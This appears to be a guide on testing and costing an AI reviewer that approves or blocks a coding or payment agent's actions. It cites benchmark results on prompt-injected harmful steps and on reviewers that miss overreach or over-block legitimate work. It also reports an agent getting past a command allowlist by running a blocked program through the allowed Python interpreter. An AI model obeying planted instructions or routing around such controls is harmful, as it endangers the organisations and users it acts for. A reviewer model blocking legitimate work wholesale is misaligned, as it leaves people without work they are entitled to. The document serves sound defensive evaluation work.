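Even a reviewer with a narrow view and no tools may stop too few harmful actions to justify its access. To find out, a tester can run the same tasks with and without it. Each task needs a clean version and a tampered one. For the invoice system, the tester could copy old invoices and change the bank account or add hidden text, then process both sets twice:

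| | Clean invoices | Tampered invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reviewer | Legitimate payments that go through | Harmful payments that go through |
| With the reviewer | Legitimate payments that still go through | Harmful payments that still go through |

The right-hand column shows how much harm the reviewer prevents, and the left-hand column shows how much work it obstructs. The policy checks should stay on in every run, because the company would keep them anyway. The tester records:

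- harmful actions executed, according to the test bank's records and not the agents' own reports;
- false approvals, including any that a policy check then caught;
- false blocks, and legitimate tasks left unfinished;
- sensitive fields that reached the reviewer, its logs or its explanations;
- the reviewer's attempts to use tools or open records it should not need.

For the last item, the tester can give the reviewer a decoy, such as a web search that does nothing except log the call.

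The reviewer's miss rate is the share of the main agent's harmful proposals that the reviewer approves. Suppose the main agent proposes harmful payments for 30 of 200 tampered invoices, and the reviewer approves three of those payments. The miss rate is 3/30, or 10%, not 3/200. If the main agent resists nearly every attack, the reviewer will have few harmful proposals to judge, so the tester should save them and reuse them in later tests.

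*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for six coding agents. All six used the same model, and another model reviewed their requests for permission. The researchers planted harmful extra steps, such as emptying a job queue, in material the agents had to read. Without the reviewer, 95.6% of the planted effects occurred; with it, 29.2% did. But the share of legitimate requirements that the agents met also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%.

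Those averages combine very different results. In Qwen Code, the reviewer prevented every planted effect, but the share of requirements met fell from 94.6% to 50.0%. In Codex, 81.7% of the planted effects still occurred. The reviewer used the same model and criteria each time, so a good result in one system is weak evidence about another. This part of the benchmark also had only two tasks.

### Choosing the test cases

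A reviewer can score well on harmful cases by blocking almost everything, so each harmful case needs a harmless one that looks the same. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless cases "safe twins". In 102 of its tasks, a user asks a coding agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each twin has the same request and command, but the tool is harmless.

With no reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A reviewer that read the whole conversation cut this to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the twins. The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. With that report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

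The tester should also check that the reviewer could have known the right answer. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. However, 132 of those actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the actions, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of them. For each harmful case, the tester should therefore write down where the reviewer could have learned that the action was forbidden. If there is no such place, the company should clarify its instructions before trying to improve the reviewer.

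A reviewer can also pass a test by luck, reaching the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it might block a stolen payment because the invoice is in Portuguese. When Siu and colleagues classified 500 refusals from *SudoBench*, 359 cited authorisation, 50 gave an unrelated reason and 91 were ambiguous. The tester should save the reviewer's reasons in a protected record and read a sample of them.

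Dummy records marked with values that exist nowhere else show where data goes, because finding such a value in a log proves that the record reached it. El Yagoubi and colleagues planted unique markers, fake identifiers in valid formats, and invented facts in ordinary language. Searching for the unique markers raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks, because the agents usually paraphrased. A simple search works well on requests assembled by ordinary code, which copies values unchanged. A person or another model has to look for the invented facts in summaries and explanations.

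The designer must hold out some test cases, so that nobody uses them to write the reviewer's instructions or decide what it can see. Apollo Research's secret set of attacks on auto mode served this purpose. Holding out whole suppliers and whole types of attack is better than splitting old invoices at random, which isn't enough because two invoices from the same supplier may be almost identical. Once the designer has studied the failures and changed the reviewer to fix them, the next test needs new cases.

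Harmful cases are also scarce. If a reviewer catches all of n independent harmful cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval), so showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 cases. A company with five dangerous actions a day would need two months to collect that many, even if it recognised every one. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

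### Testing again after a change

Earlier test results may no longer hold after a change to the reviewer's model, view or tools. Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 harmful actions to one. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the reviewer's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its reviewer returns no verdict. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, which a test that measured only misses would not have shown.

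Results also vary when nothing has changed. On three occasions, the original reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The tester should therefore run each case several times before and after a change, and compare the averages.

Between tests, the company can watch for unexplained changes in live use. OpenAI monitors how often its agents request a review, how long the review takes, how often the reviewer refuses and how often users overrule it. A sudden rise in approvals after a model update is a good reason to repeat the whole test.

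### Comparing the reviewer with a person

Without a reviewer agent, many companies would have a person approve each action. In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused 143 dangerous commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The share that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of them, and people refused only six of those, so the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

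The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. They worked in an artificial environment, so a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its reviewer performs better than people.

People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Their job was much easier than finding one bad command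 among dozens of harmless ones, because they had only 18 decisions to make, each action was plainly described, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task.

In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven bad actions, but participants approved 46% of the bad ones. So sending the right cases to a person is not enough if the person doesn't know what to look for.

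Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session had caused and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared without an explicit user request in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is encouraging because the harm was real, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic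 doesn't give the number of sessions, and its own model graded them. A company could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning its own low-risk tasks to each mode and having someone grade the results without knowing which mode produced them.

### Working out what the reviewer is worth

Suppose the main agent takes 10,000 actions a day, five of which are dangerous. The reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones, the rates Anthropic reported in March. Each day, on average, it:

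- stops 5 × 0.83 = 4.15 dangerous actions;
- misses 5 × 0.17 = 0.85;
- wrongly blocks 9,995 × 0.004, or about 40 legitimate actions.

If a dangerous action costs $2,000 and a false block costs $20 of somebody's time, the reviewer saves $8,300 and wastes about $800. That leaves about $7,500 a day to set against its running costs, the added exposure and the risk that someone compromises it. Both dollar figures are assumptions, and the result also depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

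| Dangerous actions a day | Harm avoided | Cost of false blocks | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one every ten days) | $166 | $800 | −$634 |
| 0.5 | $830 | $800 | $30 |
| 1 | $1,660 | $800 | $860 |
| 5 | $8,300 | $800 | $7,500 |
| 20 | $33,200 | $798 | $32,402 |

The reviewer is worth keeping only if the main agent attempts more than about 0.48 dangerous actions a day, or one in every 21,000 actions. If running costs and the added security risks come to $1,000 a day, the threshold rises to about 1.1 a day. The same reviewer can therefore become a bad investment if the main agent improves and attempts fewer dangerous actions.

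The company can also use the leftover amount to work out how large a security risk it can accept. At five dangerous actions a day, the reviewer is worth about $2.7 million a year. If it adds a 1% annual chance of a serious breach, that breach would have to cost about $270 million to cancel the benefit. At one dangerous action every two days, a $1.1 million breach would cancel it.

False blocks matter more than misses because nearly every action is legitimate. With five dangerous actions a day, raising the miss rate from 17% to 30% reduces the leftover amount from $7,500 to $6,200. But the reviewer costs more than it saves once it wrongly blocks more than about 4.2% of legitimate actions. In Yang and colleagues' main test, the three reviewers wrongly blocked between 10% and 37% of the legitimate actions they saw. The test's requests were deliberately vague, so the rate should be lower in ordinary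 work, but it would be unwise to assume 0.4% without checking.

A false block could cost far less than $20, since Anthropic says the agent usually has to retry only once. A sandbox could also lower the total cost by reducing the number of actions that need review. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 720 and refused seven, so false blocks would have cost at most $140 at $20 each. However, that reviewer could not stop anything harmful inside the sandbox.

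The average cost of harm can mislead too. If four dangerous payments are $500 each and a fifth is $8,000, the average is $2,000, but a reviewer that stops only the four small ones prevents $2,000 of the $10,000 loss. The tester should add up the money lost as well as count the misses.

### Comparing the alternatives

The table above compares the reviewer with no control at all, which is rarely the real alternative. If a policy check already stops four of the five dangerous actions, the reviewer can prevent at most one more. Its value then drops from $7,500 a day to about $860, and probably less, because the remaining action is likely to be harder to recognise.

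Zhu and colleagues tested simpler controls as well as a reviewer:

| Control added | Planted effects that occurred, without → with | Legitimate requirements met, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
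| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

The table shows what kind of work each control obstructs, but not which control is best, because each was tested on its own set of tasks and attacks.

A tighter sandbox is the best choice when the task doesn't need the access it removes. Network isolation stopped nearly every planted effect, and nearly all the work it blocked needed the network. Similarly, read-only mode barely limits an agent that only answers questions, but it is useless for one that must edit files. Even after seeing Anthropic's test results, Willison prefers limiting an agent's access to relying on auto mode.

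A policy check alone is enough when the company can state the rule and has a trusted fact to test. The list of forbidden commands even improved the agents' work slightly, mainly because it blocked some planted steps that would have spoiled their reports. But an agent may be able to cause the same harm another way. In one test, the list of allowed commands rejected a malicious program, but the agent ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. Someone also has to write firm rules. When Yan let participants set their own, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action.

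Sometimes the company only has to tell the main agent the rules. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to 128 tasks and reran them, none of the three coding agents proposed an action outside those limits, so a reviewer would have had nothing to catch. Adding the limits takes very little effort, but the tasks contained no attacks, so the result doesn't show that this protects against an attacker.

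Human review works best for rare actions with serious consequences. If each check takes $2 of somebody's time, checking all 10,000 actions costs $20,000 a day, twice the total harm in the example. Checking only the 20 riskiest costs $40. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and a person reviewed anything sensitive. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

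The person has to be able to judge the request, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts, so people may pay more attention to a few larger decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends showing clearly whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because those approvals may just reflect fatigue. For a large payment, the clerk should see the amount, when the account last changed and whether the bank can recall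 the money.

Finally, the company can leave a step to people. Suppose automating changes to suppliers' bank details would save $5 per change, and a fraudulent change costs $50,000. Automation loses money if it raises the chance of fraud by more than one in 10,000 changes. Showing by testing that the risk is below that would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. Few companies could run such a test, and if there are only a handful of changes a week, a clerk can make them.

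### When to narrow, replace or remove the reviewer

| Test result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Removing a field or document doesn't change any verdict in the tests, and nobody can name a fraud it would reveal | Narrow the view |
| The reviewer tries to use a tool or open a record it doesn't need | Narrow its access |
| It misses more harmful actions when it can read the attacker's text | Narrow the view to trusted facts or typed results |
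| A fixed rule gives equally good verdicts | Replace it with a policy check |
| It blocks safe twins almost as often as harmful cases | Supply the fact that separates them, or replace it with human review |
| The same harmful actions go through with and without it | Remove it |
| Its false blocks, running costs and added risks cost more than the harm it prevents | Remove it, or review fewer types of action |
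| Its approval alone can release an action too costly to get wrong | Remove that authority and require a policy check or a person as well |

A company should not remove a reviewer just because it has blocked nothing for a month. The main agent may have stopped proposing harmful actions, or the reviewer may have started approving them. Showing the reviewer the saved harmful proposals again will help the company tell which happened. If the reviewer still blocks them, the company can compare the lower danger rate with the break-even point. If it now approves them, the company should stop relying on its approvals until it finds out what changed.
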